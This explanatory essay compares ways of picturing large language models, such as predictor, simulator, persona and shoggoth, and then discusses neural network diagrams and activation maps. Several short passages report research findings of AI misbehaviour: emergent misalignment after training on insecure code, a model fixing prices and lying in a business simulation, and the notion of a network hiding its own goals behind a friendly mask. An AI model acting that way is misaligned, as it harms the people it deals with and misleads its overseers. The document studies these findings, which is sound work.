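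McCoy and colleagues predicted that accuracy would depend on how common a task is, how probable the correct output is as a piece of text and, to a smaller degree, how probable the input is. They expected this even in tasks with a single correct answer, where probability ought to be irrelevant. The reason comes from Bayes' rule, by which the output that maximises P(output | input), its probability given the input, also maximises

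P(input | output) × P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is as text. When a task has only one correct answer, the first factor should be zero for every other candidate. A trained network only approximates this factor, so it gives some wrong answers a value slightly above zero.

| Candidate answer | Fit to the coded message | Relative commonness as text | Product |
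|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but odd sentence | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Wrong but ordinary sentence | 0.001 | 10,000 | 10 |

The odds favor the wrong sentence by about eleven to one. If the correct sentence were equally ordinary, the odds would favor it by 900 to one. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a network's errors should look as if it carried out this calculation, not that it does so. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly presents the work as an analysis at the "computational level", the vision scientist David Marr's term for studying which problem a system solves rather than how it solves it.

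The experiments tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was the shift cipher, which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. To vary the probability of the answers without changing the cipher procedure, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, replaced some words with unlikely ones of the same length, then shuffled the words of the altered sentences. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

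| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy in the more probable case | Accuracy in the less probable case |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher with a shift of 13 | 51% (ordinary sentence) | 13% (improbable word sequence) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (result is an ordinary sentence) | 53% (result is improbable) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (most common variant) | 23% (rare variant) |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% (ordinary input) | 11% (improbable input) |

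The individual errors also fit the prediction. A shift of 13 is a popular way to hide spoilers on internet forums, and it occurs over 100 times as often in internet text as a shift of 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English with the right number of words, most of them wrong.

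The predictor model suggested these results and picturing a person working through the alphabet would not have, which is strong evidence for the model. But its predictions are comparative. McCoy and colleagues say that one case will be harder than another, and explicitly do not say that a language model cannot do the harder one. They also left out the effects of instruction tuning.

### What training for reasoning changed

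That omission became more important when developers began to train models on reasoning problems as well as on text. An early example was OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, which generates a hidden chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve these chains.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared. For example, o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters, a much rarer task. Output probability still affected accuracy, which rose on shift ciphers from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

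Near-perfect scores can hide a difference in difficulty, so they also made some tasks harder and counted the tokens in o1's hidden text. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also used far more tokens for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, with almost the same accuracy.

In the invented example above, spelling out each letter might reduce the fit of the wrong sentence from 0.001 to 0.00001. The wrong sentence's product would then be 0.1, and the correct sentence would be nine times as likely. How common a sentence is would still matter, but it would decide the output in fewer cases. McCoy and colleagues suggest that probability could also affect which of several chains of thought a system chooses, since it may favour those that lead to a plausible-looking answer.

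*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) describes something similar in DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model. When R1 decoded ciphers, its reasoning often cast doubt on its output because it "does not make sense in English". This check is sensible for most messages but harmful when the message is a string of random words. In one encoding task, where the correct answer is always gibberish, R1 produced the right intermediate steps but a wrong final answer.

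These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and a newer one may get every item right. A perfect score on easy ciphers would not refute the predictor model, but it would leave it with less to explain because there would be no pattern of errors. Next-word prediction alone was already an incomplete description of the reasoning model o1. For such models, the teleological approach must account for every kind of training that shaped the system, as McCoy and colleagues acknowledge.

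### A simulator of many characters

Text on the internet comes from people who differ in knowledge, style and purpose. To predict the rest of a speech by Barack Obama, a network has to track his manner and opinions, and to predict a forum thread it has to track several people who may disagree. *Simulators*, a 2022 LessWrong essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, drew on this to make a new comparison between a language model and a simulation engine, or the laws of physics. In this comparison, the characters in the model's text are like the things those laws govern. The engine can simulate characters who disagree without favoring any of them, and it can simulate an honest character as easily as a liar.

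Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds made a related proposal in *Role play with large language models* (Nature, 2023), which describes a chatbot as playing a part. An observer can then keep using words like "believes" and "wants" for the part without applying them to the network.

Their example of a game of twenty questions shows how this differs from imagining one person behind the screen. A human player who says "I have thought of an object" has chosen one, but a language model can output the same words when its computation has not selected any object. If the user regenerates the final reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A chatbot that writes hidden reasoning before it replies could record a choice there, so the test works best on a system without that step.

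The simulator model predicts that behaviour will follow whichever character or document the context implies. Marks and colleagues report several cases that fit. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the line "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the line as part of a computer file, a plausible place for it to occur, adding closing brackets and technical settings instead of writing a poem. Human characters also appear in answers where they don't belong. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* reports that Claude told staff it would deliver snacks in person "wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie".

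A character can affect the engine too, because the network's earlier output becomes part of its input. In a LessWrong post, Dumas retells an anecdote from janus about stories in which a character introduces a magic book and declares that whatever is written in it will shape the rest of the story. The character then writes in the book. Those words become part of the context and steer what comes next, which has no counterpart in the laws of physics.

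Ibrahim and Cheng recommend treating model behaviour as simulation because this does not treat outputs as signs of inner states. This view avoids anthropomorphizing the network, but the output it describes still contains many human characters. It also fits a model that has only been through the first phase of training better than a finished one. A neutral simulation engine would continue the list in a document headed "Instructions for synthesizing anthrax" with the first step already filled in. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, when given such a document, always changed the subject.

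### A library or a market

Some social scientists and psychologists compare AI to institutions. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), a short article in Science, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, and argue against thinking of the models primarily as intelligent agents. These technologies and institutions all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, though nobody supposes that the price itself knows anything.

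Comparing a model to a library leads to questions about whose writing went into it, what its summary of that writing omits and who controls access. Asking what the model wants makes little sense on this comparison, because a library has no view on the books it holds. The comparison also predicts that a model will be most reliable on subjects many people have written about, and weak where little has been written.

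GPT-4 does better on common tasks than on rare ones, which fits this prediction. Marks and colleagues cite another result that fits it, in which language models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in their training text. They also cite evidence against it from small language models, which seem to have acquired new abilities when trained on difficult chess puzzles. Outside language, networks have reached superhuman strength at chess and Go from random starting weights, without any record of human games. As developers rely more on training by reward, less of what a model can do has to come from the record of human culture.

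The cultural-technology model also has trouble with systems that act. Marks and colleagues report a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to run a business for maximum profit, arranged with other sellers to fix prices and made false statements in negotiations. Libraries don't do this, but markets and bureaucracies do produce outcomes that nobody in them chose, so a supporter of the model could still describe the behaviour in institutional terms. That description would not have let anyone predict that this system, with these instructions, would fix prices. The model is better suited to questions about a whole society's use of AI than to predicting a single reply.

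### The creature behind the mask

The shoggoth is probably the best-known non-human picture of AI among people who work in the field. In H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, shoggoths are shapeless creatures that an older race bred as labourers and that later rebelled. In drawings that circulated online from late 2022, a tentacled shoggoth represents the language model, and the small smiling mask it holds up represents the friendly chatbot.

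The drawing reasonably gives the network no human form, since its hidden layers look nothing like a face. But the creature holds the mask for a reason and might take it off. The drawing is therefore anthropomorphic despite the tentacles, because it attributes to the network a person's motives for pretending, concealing and waiting for an opportunity.

A defender of the shoggoth picture could reply that the creature's motives need not be human. Marks and colleagues define the shoggoth view as the claim that the underlying network has its own agency and a psychology that may be alien or inscrutable, and that it plays the assistant for its own purposes. By agency they mean having preferences about the future, reasoning about consequences and acting to bring about preferred outcomes. The networks that learned Go without human games show that training can produce goal-directed behaviour without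 human behaviour to imitate. So a goal-directed process that belongs to no character is a serious possibility, and a researcher can describe it without mentioning masks or deceit.

The word "alien" also covers several claims, which *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) separates. It may mean that an AI has an unusual origin and mixture of abilities, as when Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI calls advanced AI an "alien mind". It may also refer to goals that differ from ours, or to ideas that people would have been unlikely to think of. The paper adds the possibility that networks use distinctions for which people have no concept. Any of these can be true without the others, but the drawing suggests all of them.

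The strong shoggoth view predicts that a trained network should show coherent goals of its own when it is not playing the assistant. The continuation of the cat-poem line as a computer file counts against this, since the output shows no purpose beyond plausible text. This evidence is not decisive, because the view allows those goals to stay hidden until some rare situation, which makes it difficult to refute by observing ordinary behaviour.

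### The case for a human-like character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, argue for keeping a person in the model. In their persona selection model, a network learns during pre-training to predict documents, and so to simulate many characters, or personas. In post-training, developers refine one of these personas, the "Assistant", by rewarding some of its replies in conversations with a user. A user of the chatbot mostly deals with the Assistant, which resembles a character in a story that the network writes. Marks and his colleagues think it is sensible to speak of a character's beliefs and goals, even if it is risky to speak of the network's. They credit the basic idea to earlier writers, including janus and Shanahan.

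Under this conceptual model, training the Assistant to give a particular reply to a request should make it more like the sort of character who would reply that way. The best evidence for this is a finding called emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code in answer to simple requests, and it then expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world in conversations that had nothing to do with code. Insecure code and threats suggest the same kind of author, even though they have few words in common.

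In a follow-up that strengthens the case, researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for it, and the trained model did not become broadly harmful. The replies were the same in both cases. Only what they implied about the writer had changed, since someone who supplies flawed code on request is following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this to a child who plays a bully in a school play and learns acting. The difference would be hard to explain by the words in the replies.

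In another experiment, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they later told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German, as an author would after reading a description of the character.

Evidence also comes from inside networks. One study of a harmful version of GPT-4o identified a feature that controlled much of the harmful behaviour and also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in activation space, the "Assistant Axis", with the Assistant at one end, close to helpful human professionals. Pushing activations away from the Assistant end made models stop presenting themselves as AI assistants. The axis was already present before post-training.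 However, Marks and colleagues warn that features left over from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones. If so, current methods would make the network look more human than it is.

### What the persona model leaves open

Chatbots also make mistakes that no ordinary character would. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed it in its hidden reasoning, then answered that it was incorrect, then that it was correct. Other chatbots have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the network's limits as an author. If a character in a novel claims that water boils at 50°C, the author may have intended the mistake or may not know better, but is still writing the character either way. The researchers would count the behaviour as evidence against their model only if the text had some other purpose, such as carrying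 a coded message.

The explanation is reasonable in each case, but it makes the model less useful for prediction, because human-like behaviour counts as support for the model and most inhuman behaviour is explained as a failure of execution. To predict those failures, one has to go back to something like the predictor model, which gives a reason to expect errors when the correct answer is improbable.

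The persona model also leaves open whether the character is the only thing in the system that pursues goals. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities without choosing between them. The range runs from the shoggoth, which has goals of its own, to an "operating system" that runs the Assistant as a neutral simulation. A "router", a simple mechanism that switches between personas, falls between the two.

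A hypothetical example shows why a router would matter. Suppose a network can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn a router that switches to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case users still get a misleading answer, but studying either character for signs of dishonesty would reveal nothing, because Bob is honest and Alice never speaks.

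The current evidence settles little, as one experiment shows. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user proposed a coin toss. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, so the network had to continue the user's words, not the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variations, it usually gave the preferred result a much higher probability, while before post-training, the network gave each side about 50%.

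A purely neutral simulator of users and coins should not do this, but a shoggoth with the Assistant's preferences would, and so would an operating system in which the Assistant's traits had spread to other characters. Dumas reads the result as the mask influencing the shoggoth. Each of these accounts can explain the finding after the fact, so the experiment rules out only the strictest form of the simulator model. Marks and colleagues say that such observations give little evidence either way about where agency lies.

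### When mental terms earn their place

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a general defence of mental terms that does not depend on looking inside a system. He distinguished three ways of predicting behaviour. The physical stance means working from the physics, which for a language model would resemble tracing every multiplication. The design stance means assuming that a thing will do what it is for, as people do with an alarm clock. The intentional stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and working out what it would then rationally do. Dennett's standard example was a chess computer, whose opponent cannot follow the electronics but can assume that the machine "wants" to protect its queen and will choose a good move.

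Dennett held that a system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the full sense, with no further hidden fact required. Other philosophers disagree. Freire and colleagues separate useful "as-if" descriptions from stronger claims about understanding or consciousness, which need their own evidence. They also point to the ELIZA effect, named after a simple 1960s chatbot. Users found empathy in the program although it had no means of producing any, which shows that the readiness to see a mind can come entirely from the observer.

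The weaker version is enough for choosing a depiction. It justifies a mental term to the extent that the term predicts better than the available alternatives. "GPT-4 knows the cipher" fails this test. A person who can decode one message with a shift of 13 can decode any other, so the sentence implies similar accuracy on ordinary and jumbled messages, but GPT-4's accuracy was 51% on ordinary messages and 13% on jumbled ones. "The Assistant has become the kind of character who harms people" did better because it connected insecure code with threats. The teleological approach of McCoy and colleagues is closer to Dennett's design stance, although nobody designed the individual weights.

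*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a more systematic test of the word "believes." For each case, the procedure collects three probability reports and thirteen yes-or-no decisions from a model. It estimates a hidden belief from the reports and uses it to predict the decisions, then estimates one from the decisions and uses it to predict the reports. If a model reports a 90% chance of rain but its decisions fit a 20% chance, calling the report its belief does not help predict its decisions.

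In a second experiment in the same work, the program generates five different passages of reasoning for each case and then five probability answers from each passage. The experiment measures how much of the variation in the answers comes from differences between the passages. A large share would mean that the "belief" depends on which reasoning the program happened to generate, and that another run might produce a different one, as in the twenty-questions problem.

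### One false answer, three explanations

Suppose a user asks where the world's oldest train station is, and a chatbot replies "London" without any sign of doubt. If the correct answer is Manchester, as Shardlow and Przybyła say, people would call this reply a hallucination.

On the predictor model, the network outputs "London" because the word is very common in texts about trains and the network encodes the correct answer only imprecisely. The same model also explains the confidence, since reference texts usually state a building's location without hedging. On the role-play model, the network plays the knowledgeable speaker that the context calls for, whether or not it has the fact. On the persona selection model, either the network lacks the fact and the Assistant is sincerely wrong, or post-training has produced an Assistant who bluffs.

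All three can explain the answer once it has appeared. They differ in what they expect when an experimenter changes something.

| Change | Predictor | Role play | Persona selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about facts that are equally well documented but have rarer names as answers | More errors | Little change | Little change |
| Put the question to a cautious archivist in a story | No specific prediction | More hedging, perhaps another city | More hedging in the story, but the Assistant's usual manner afterwards |
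| Train the model on false medical answers, then ask about railways | Damage mainly to medical answers | No specific prediction without an account of training | Damage spreads to railways and to conduct in general |

The cipher experiments support the predictor's entry in the first row, although they tested decoding sentences, not recalling facts. For the last row, Marks and colleagues report that training on incorrect medical answers leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated contexts, as the persona model predicts. Generating the answer repeatedly would also help distinguish the two kinds of false answer. If the chatbot names London every time, the network has probably learned a wrong association. If it names London, Paris and Liverpool with equal confidence, it has no settled answer, and the confidence comes from the role it is playing.

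The explanations also lead to different repairs. Someone who accepts the predictor's explanation would give the system a way to look the answer up, much as McCoy and colleagues suggest running program code for tasks that should not depend on probability. Someone using the role-play model would change the instructions so that they call for a speaker who admits uncertainty. Under the persona model, how the system is trained to be cautious also matters. Marks and colleagues discuss a chatbot with confidential instructions that replies "I don't know" when a user asks about them. Because the reply is untrue, they expect that rewarding it would produce an Assistant more willing to lie, and they recommend training the chatbot to say that it can't reveal the instructions.

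## What do diagrams of neural networks show and leave out?

When engineers explain a network to each other, they usually draw its parts and the connections between them. *Number and quality of diagrams in scholarly publications* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) found at least one such system diagram in 124 of the 195 long papers at ACL 2017, a leading conference on language processing. These diagrams are older than the phrase "artificial intelligence", and the first ones looked much more biological than today's do.

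### From triangles to blocks

In *Introduction to ‘Blueprints for Intelligence’*, the artist and designer Philipp Schmitt tells the history of the field through diagrams from research published between 1943 and 2020. He argues that drawings of networks first borrowed from anatomy and gradually came to use the blocks and arrows of engineering.

Schmitt's first example is a 1943 paper in which the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts described an artificial neuron and combined several of them to carry out logical operations. According to Schmitt, McCulloch's daughter Taffy, then about 17, sketched the figures. Her neurons are triangles that recall Santiago Ramón y Cajal's drawings of brain cells, and no two are quite alike. In the paper's notation, a connecting line that ends in a thick dot is an input that helps the next neuron fire, and a line that loops around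 the neuron's tip is an input that stops it from firing, though Schmitt sees the loop as tying information to its receiver so that it can't slip off. The figures look like anatomical drawings, but a reader who knows the rules can use them as circuit diagrams and calculate what each circuit does.

Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1958 was both a program for telling simple shapes apart and a room-sized machine. Its diagrams show an image falling on a "retina" of 400 points. Schmitt points out that this retina is square, unlike any animal's, and that the hand-drawn connections look more like the machine's tangle of wires than like nerves. Rosenblatt meant the word "retina" seriously, since he regarded the Perceptron primarily as a model of the brain.

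Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium (1959) learned to translate Morse code into text. Its parts were described as demons, each of which recognised one letter and shouted to a "decision demon" when that letter came up. Schmitt suggests that a bodiless demon might distract people less than other creatures would, but concedes that people also imagine demons in their own image. He reproduces a drawing by Leanne Hinton, which his caption dates to 1959 but lists as published in a 1977 psychology textbook. The drawing is therefore better evidence of how psychologists taught the system than of how Selfridge drew it.

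As networks grew, illustrators stopped drawing every neuron. At first they drew a few and added an ellipsis, and later they drew a whole layer as a rectangle. A rectangle marked 32 × 32 stands for 1,024 neurons. The diagram of AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, shows the layers as nested three-dimensional boxes, and its top is cut off. Little is lost, because AlexNet ran on two graphics chips and the cropped upper half has the same layout as the lower half. Schmitt sees the cropping as an apt sign of how the network has disappeared from view. He describes later diagrams as looking like flowcharts.

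### The biological words that stayed

Engineers still use biological and psychological terms for parts of neural networks, so Schmitt is wrong to claim, in both the essay and a shorter version, *Blueprints Of Intelligence*, that the earlier biological connotations have disappeared from the words as well as the pictures. The units are still called neurons, and "attention" (the step that combines information from different positions in a text) and "memory" are standard names for parts of a network. The memory in a "long short-term memory" network is a list of numbers that the network carries from one step to the next. *Why scholars are diagramming neural network models* (Marshall, Jay and Freitas, 2021) notes that such metaphorical names are common as labels for layers. A flowchart that shows nothing resembling a body may therefore still have psychological terms in some of its boxes.

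Some pictures of neural networks also keep the comparison with biology. The chapter *Critical Challenges for the Visual Representation of Deep Neural Networks* (Browne, Swift and Gardner, 2018) cites a 2017 post by the chip company Graphcore titled *Inside an AI 'brain'*, and a Wired gallery that calls Graphcore's pictures "brain scans". A brain scan usually records a particular brain, often while it is active, but one of the Graphcore pictures the chapter lists shows the structure of an image classifier, which is closer to a wiring plan.

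The visual half of Schmitt's thesis has more support. Marshall and colleagues sorted the 119 neural network diagrams from ACL 2017 by style and found that 58 relied mainly on rectangles and 19 on circles. The circles commonly stood for the numbers in a list, with no suggestion of nerve cells. The count covers one conference in one year, so it cannot show a trend. Schmitt's collection cannot show one either, because he favoured diagrams that were the first of their style and authors whom histories of the field had neglected. He calls the collection incomplete and subjective. It is good evidence that block diagrams came after neuron diagrams, but weak evidence of how far they replaced them.

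### One small network in different styles

The two-unit network, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is on, is small enough to draw in any of these styles. The circles-and-lines drawing has five circles in three columns: the two inputs on the left, the hidden units h1 and h2 in the middle, and the output on the right. Four lines run from the inputs to the hidden units, and two run from the hidden units to the output. A reader can count the units and see that each input connects to both hidden units.

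The reader can't tell from the drawing what the network does, because changing the weights on the last two lines is enough to give it a different task without changing the drawing.

| Weights on h1 and h2 | Output with no input on | One input on | Both on | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Exactly one |
| 1 and −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | At least one |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Both |

An illustrator can show the weights by drawing thicker lines for larger weights and using a different colour for negative ones. Ecologists have used this style, the "neural interpretation diagram", for models of animal habitats, and Browne redrew two examples. In the two-unit network, the line from h2 to the output would be twice as thick as the others and a different colour, so a reader would see that h2's value is subtracted. But the lines into h1 and h2 would still look identical, because the two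 units differ only in h2's constant −1, which the drawing leaves out because it doesn't belong to any line. Without that constant, the network would output 0, −1 or −2 and fail at its task.

In the block style, the same network is a row of three boxes joined by arrows and labelled "input, 2", "weighted sum + ReLU, 2" and "weighted sum, 1". This drawing includes the ReLU, the bend that the task requires and that plain circles and lines omit. A reader can also work out that training has to set nine numbers: four weights and two constants in the hidden layer, and two weights and one constant in the output. However, the drawing doesn't show the individual units, and it still fits all three tasks in the table.

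Blocks are popular because they can depict large networks. Connecting one list of 2,048 numbers to another would take 4,194,304 lines in the circles-and-lines style but takes one arrow in the block style. An author whose model has 24 identical layers can also draw one layer and write "× 24" beside it.

A third style is a grid with a coloured cell for each weight. For the hidden layer of the small network, the grid would be a two-by-two square in a single colour, with a separate strip for the constants 0 and −1. This style leaves out the least, since a reader with a colour key and the formula for a unit could calculate every output. It is also the hardest to use. One grid for those two lists of 2,048 numbers would have more than four million cells.

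TensorFlow Playground, a teaching tool by Smilkov and Carter, draws a network as circles and lines and adds a picture of what each unit does. Every hidden unit appears as a small square map of its activation for all combinations of the two inputs. With inputs between 0 and 1, the square for h1 would brighten steadily from one corner to the opposite one. The square for h2 would stay dark across half its area before brightening, which would make the effect of the −1 easy to see. During training, the squares change as the weights do. These maps work because there are only two inputs. A greyscale photograph of 32 × 32 pixels has 1,024, too many for a flat square to show all their combinations.

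### Why training leaves the diagram unchanged

An architecture diagram shows the layers and connections that engineers chose before training, but not the weights that training sets. The same diagram describes a language model when its weights are still random and it produces gibberish, and months later when it can answer questions.

The same architecture diagram can also describe models that behave very differently. For example, the model that turned harmful after training on insecure code would have the same diagram before and after that training.

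Marshall and colleagues say that system diagrams almost always depict the training procedure, though authors usually leave the loss function (the formula for the error that training reduces) to the mathematics in the text. A drawing of the procedure doesn't show its result. The same researchers observe that authors rarely try to draw the meanings a network has learned to encode and prefer to label them, because spaces with many dimensions are hard to picture.

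Despite these omissions, the diagrams still suit their usual purpose, which is to let another engineer understand or rebuild a design. Schmitt compares them to architects' blueprints, which show the design of a house but not who later lived there.

### Does a drawing of four circles mean four?

If network diagrams work like blueprints, specialists should agree on how to read them. Guy Clarke Marshall, André Freitas and Caroline Jay tested this with interviews in *How Researchers Use Diagrams in Communicating Neural Network Systems* (2020). Their 12 participants were doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and data scientists, most of them specialists in language or image processing. Each interview lasted about an hour and included six diagrams from recent conference papers.

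Participants disagreed about whether a row of four or five circles meant a list of exactly that many numbers. Two took the drawing literally, and one of them said, "If you have four, it means you have four." Five thought the number was arbitrary, three were unsure or would have checked the text, and the other two didn't comment. The literal reading would be right for the two-unit network, but too low by a factor of hundreds for a layer with 2,048 numbers.

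The participants also disagreed about which diagrams they liked. Their agreement was 0.09 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and one diagram got six votes in favour and six against. Ten of the 12 remarked on the lack of a standard visual language. Three said they looked at the diagram before reading the text, so a misreading could shape how they understood the rest of the paper.

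The researchers already knew all the participants. They did not check whether anyone's interpretation was correct, so the study shows that specialists disagree but not how often they are wrong.

In *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams*, Marshall, Jay and Freitas (2021) randomly sampled 114 papers from conferences held between 2016 and 2018 and found that 40 contained a network diagram. An expert recorded which of 69 possible features each diagram had.

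| Property | Share of the 40 diagrams |
|---|---|
| Arrows with a direction | 92.5% |
| An ellipsis for parts not drawn | 60% |
| No indication of dimensions | 52.5% |
| Labels on the layers | 47.5% |
| An example input | 42.5% |
| Any indication of data resources | 10% |
| A formal diagram language, such as the UML that software engineers use | 0% |

No two diagrams used the same set of graphical devices. Marshall and colleagues sorted the diagrams into four groups, and the largest, with 16 diagrams, was "unorthodox", for those that didn't fit the other three. More than half of the diagrams gave no dimensions, so readers often couldn't tell from the picture whether four circles stood for exactly four units.

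The interviews led to 12 guidelines, such as including the input and output of the whole system, using colour only when it means something, and taking care with precise numbers of objects. The analysis of ACL 2017 found that papers whose diagrams followed at least ten of the guidelines tended to have more citations after three years, but only two of the 12 were significantly related to citations when tested individually. This is weak evidence that the guidelines work, because skilled writers may produce both better diagrams and better papers, and a citation doesn't show that anyone understood the figure.

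*An evidence-based guidance framework for neural network system diagrams* (Marshall, Freitas and Jay, 2025) summarises a more direct test by Bäuerle and co-authors, who built Net2Vis, a program that draws diagrams of image networks automatically. Ten researchers with modest experience answered eight factual questions about well-known networks, such as how many convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filter across an image) each one had. Their answers were more accurate with Net2Vis than with TensorBoard, another automatic tool, but not significantly more accurate than with the diagrams from the original papers. All eight questions were about architecture, so a reader could have answered them correctly without learning what the networks had been trained to recognise.

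Marshall and colleagues also tested their guidelines with ten AI researchers, who revised their own diagrams and commented on other people's. They report high ratings for usability and usefulness. Like the interviews, this study involved specialists, so we can't tell from this work how well a newspaper reader would understand such diagrams.

### The diagram as a portrait of its makers

Schmitt is interested in what a diagram reveals about the researchers who drew it and how they think about cognition, more than in whether it explains a network. The square retina, for instance, shows which parts of seeing Rosenblatt kept and which he simplified away. Schmitt also saw researchers at a New York University laboratory trace diagrams in the air while discussing ideas as general as "learning". He infers that diagrams help people invent new networks as well as describe existing ones. One of Marshall's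 interviewees similarly reported drawing diagrams before, during and after building a system.

According to UC Santa Barbara's news site, the humanities scholar Fabian Offert thinks images made from a network reveal "the perspective of the people who built the machine" as well as the machine's own odd view of the world. To explain one puzzling case involving cliffs, the researcher Gabriel Goh suggested that the builders had used pictures of cliffs as negative examples, which show a network what it should not detect. Offert thinks this is probably right. If so, the cliffs result from a human decision that no architecture diagram would record. The artist Terence Broad has instead trained image-generating networks without any dataset of pictures, which removes one of the usual human influences on their output.

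*Anatomy of an AI System* (2018), by Kate Crawford and Vladan Joler, diagrams the natural resources, data and human labour behind an Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Conventional diagrams leave almost all of this out. Only 10% of those in Marshall's sample indicated data resources of any kind, and a labelled box was enough to count.

Schmitt ends by asking whether such diagrams portray AI better than science-fiction robots do. He grants that most people can't understand or relate to them, and suggests that this may be their best feature, because a reader who can't see a person in the picture might think about its makers' ideas instead. The idea is appealing, but he doesn't test it. Readers might just as easily conclude that the subject is beyond them, which is close to Dihal and Duarte's objection to pictures of descending code. An unreadable diagram can also impress people without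 informing them. Marshall and colleagues suspect that a good-looking diagram improves a paper's chances in peer review.

His approach also works best on the old drawings. Lay readers can find much more to interpret in a retina or a demon than in a row of grey boxes, and he says the field has moved towards boxes. Readers need a guide even for the old drawings, and the poetic interpretation of the loops in the 1943 paper missed what the symbol meant.

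A network diagram has a clear advantage over a picture of a robot because it doesn't suggest a body or motives the system lacks. Whether it also informs readers depends on the network's size and on what accompanies the diagram. A patient reader with no training can follow the five circles of the two-unit network if the weights, the constant and a table of outputs are printed beside them. No drawing of a chatbot can be that complete. A block diagram illustrating an article about one chatbot would also fit every other model of the same design, whatever each had learned.

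## What is lost when a layer is flattened into a map?

A scatter plot of a network's activations changes as the weights change, unlike a block diagram, which looks the same before and after training. To make one, a researcher runs a few thousand inputs through the network and records one hidden layer's activations for each. A program then plots each input as a dot, so that inputs with similar activations should end up close together. Hohman and colleagues count such plots among the standard ways of visualising deep learning.

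*Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, a Utrecht University web page on work that Rauber and colleagues published in 2017, describes a network that classified digits in SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. On a map with one colour per digit, each colour split roughly into two clusters, one of bright digits on dark backgrounds and the other of dark digits on bright backgrounds. The labels recorded only the digits, not whether they were bright or dark.

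A map can show patterns that nobody would notice by reading columns of activations. But reducing thousands of numbers to two always discards something, and the methods for doing so, called projections, differ in what they discard.

### Four points that do not fit on a page

A flat map cannot keep more than three points at equal distances from each other. A fourth has to sit above the page, at the top of a pyramid. Each extra dimension makes room for one more point, so a residual stream of 2,048 numbers has room for 2,049. On paper, the least uneven arrangement of four such points is a square, whose diagonals are 41% longer than its sides. With 2,049 points, even the best drawing puts some pair at least 44 times as far apart as another pair.

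Real data can come close to this case. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) points out that the distances between points in many high-dimensional datasets are nearly equal.

A weaker goal than preserving distances is to place neighbours close together on the map and non-neighbours farther apart. Even this can be impossible on a page. Suppose one input has a hundred neighbours, none of which are neighbours of each other. Only five dots fit within a given distance of a central dot while staying more than that distance from one another, so the map must misplace the other 95. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization* (Snoeck, Bergam and Verma, 2025) proves that for nearly all patterns of neighbours, the number of dimensions needed grows with the logarithm of the number of points, and that this typically holds even when the data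 have clear clusters. Many of these patterns would never occur in a trained network, so the proof rules out a method that always works but doesn't establish how inaccurate the map of a particular layer is.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) dates from the early twentieth century and works like casting a shadow. It subtracts the average from all the points, then finds the direction along which they vary most and the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first. These directions are the first two principal components, and the map shows each point's position along them. No other flat shadow keeps more of the variance, as de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review of the field.

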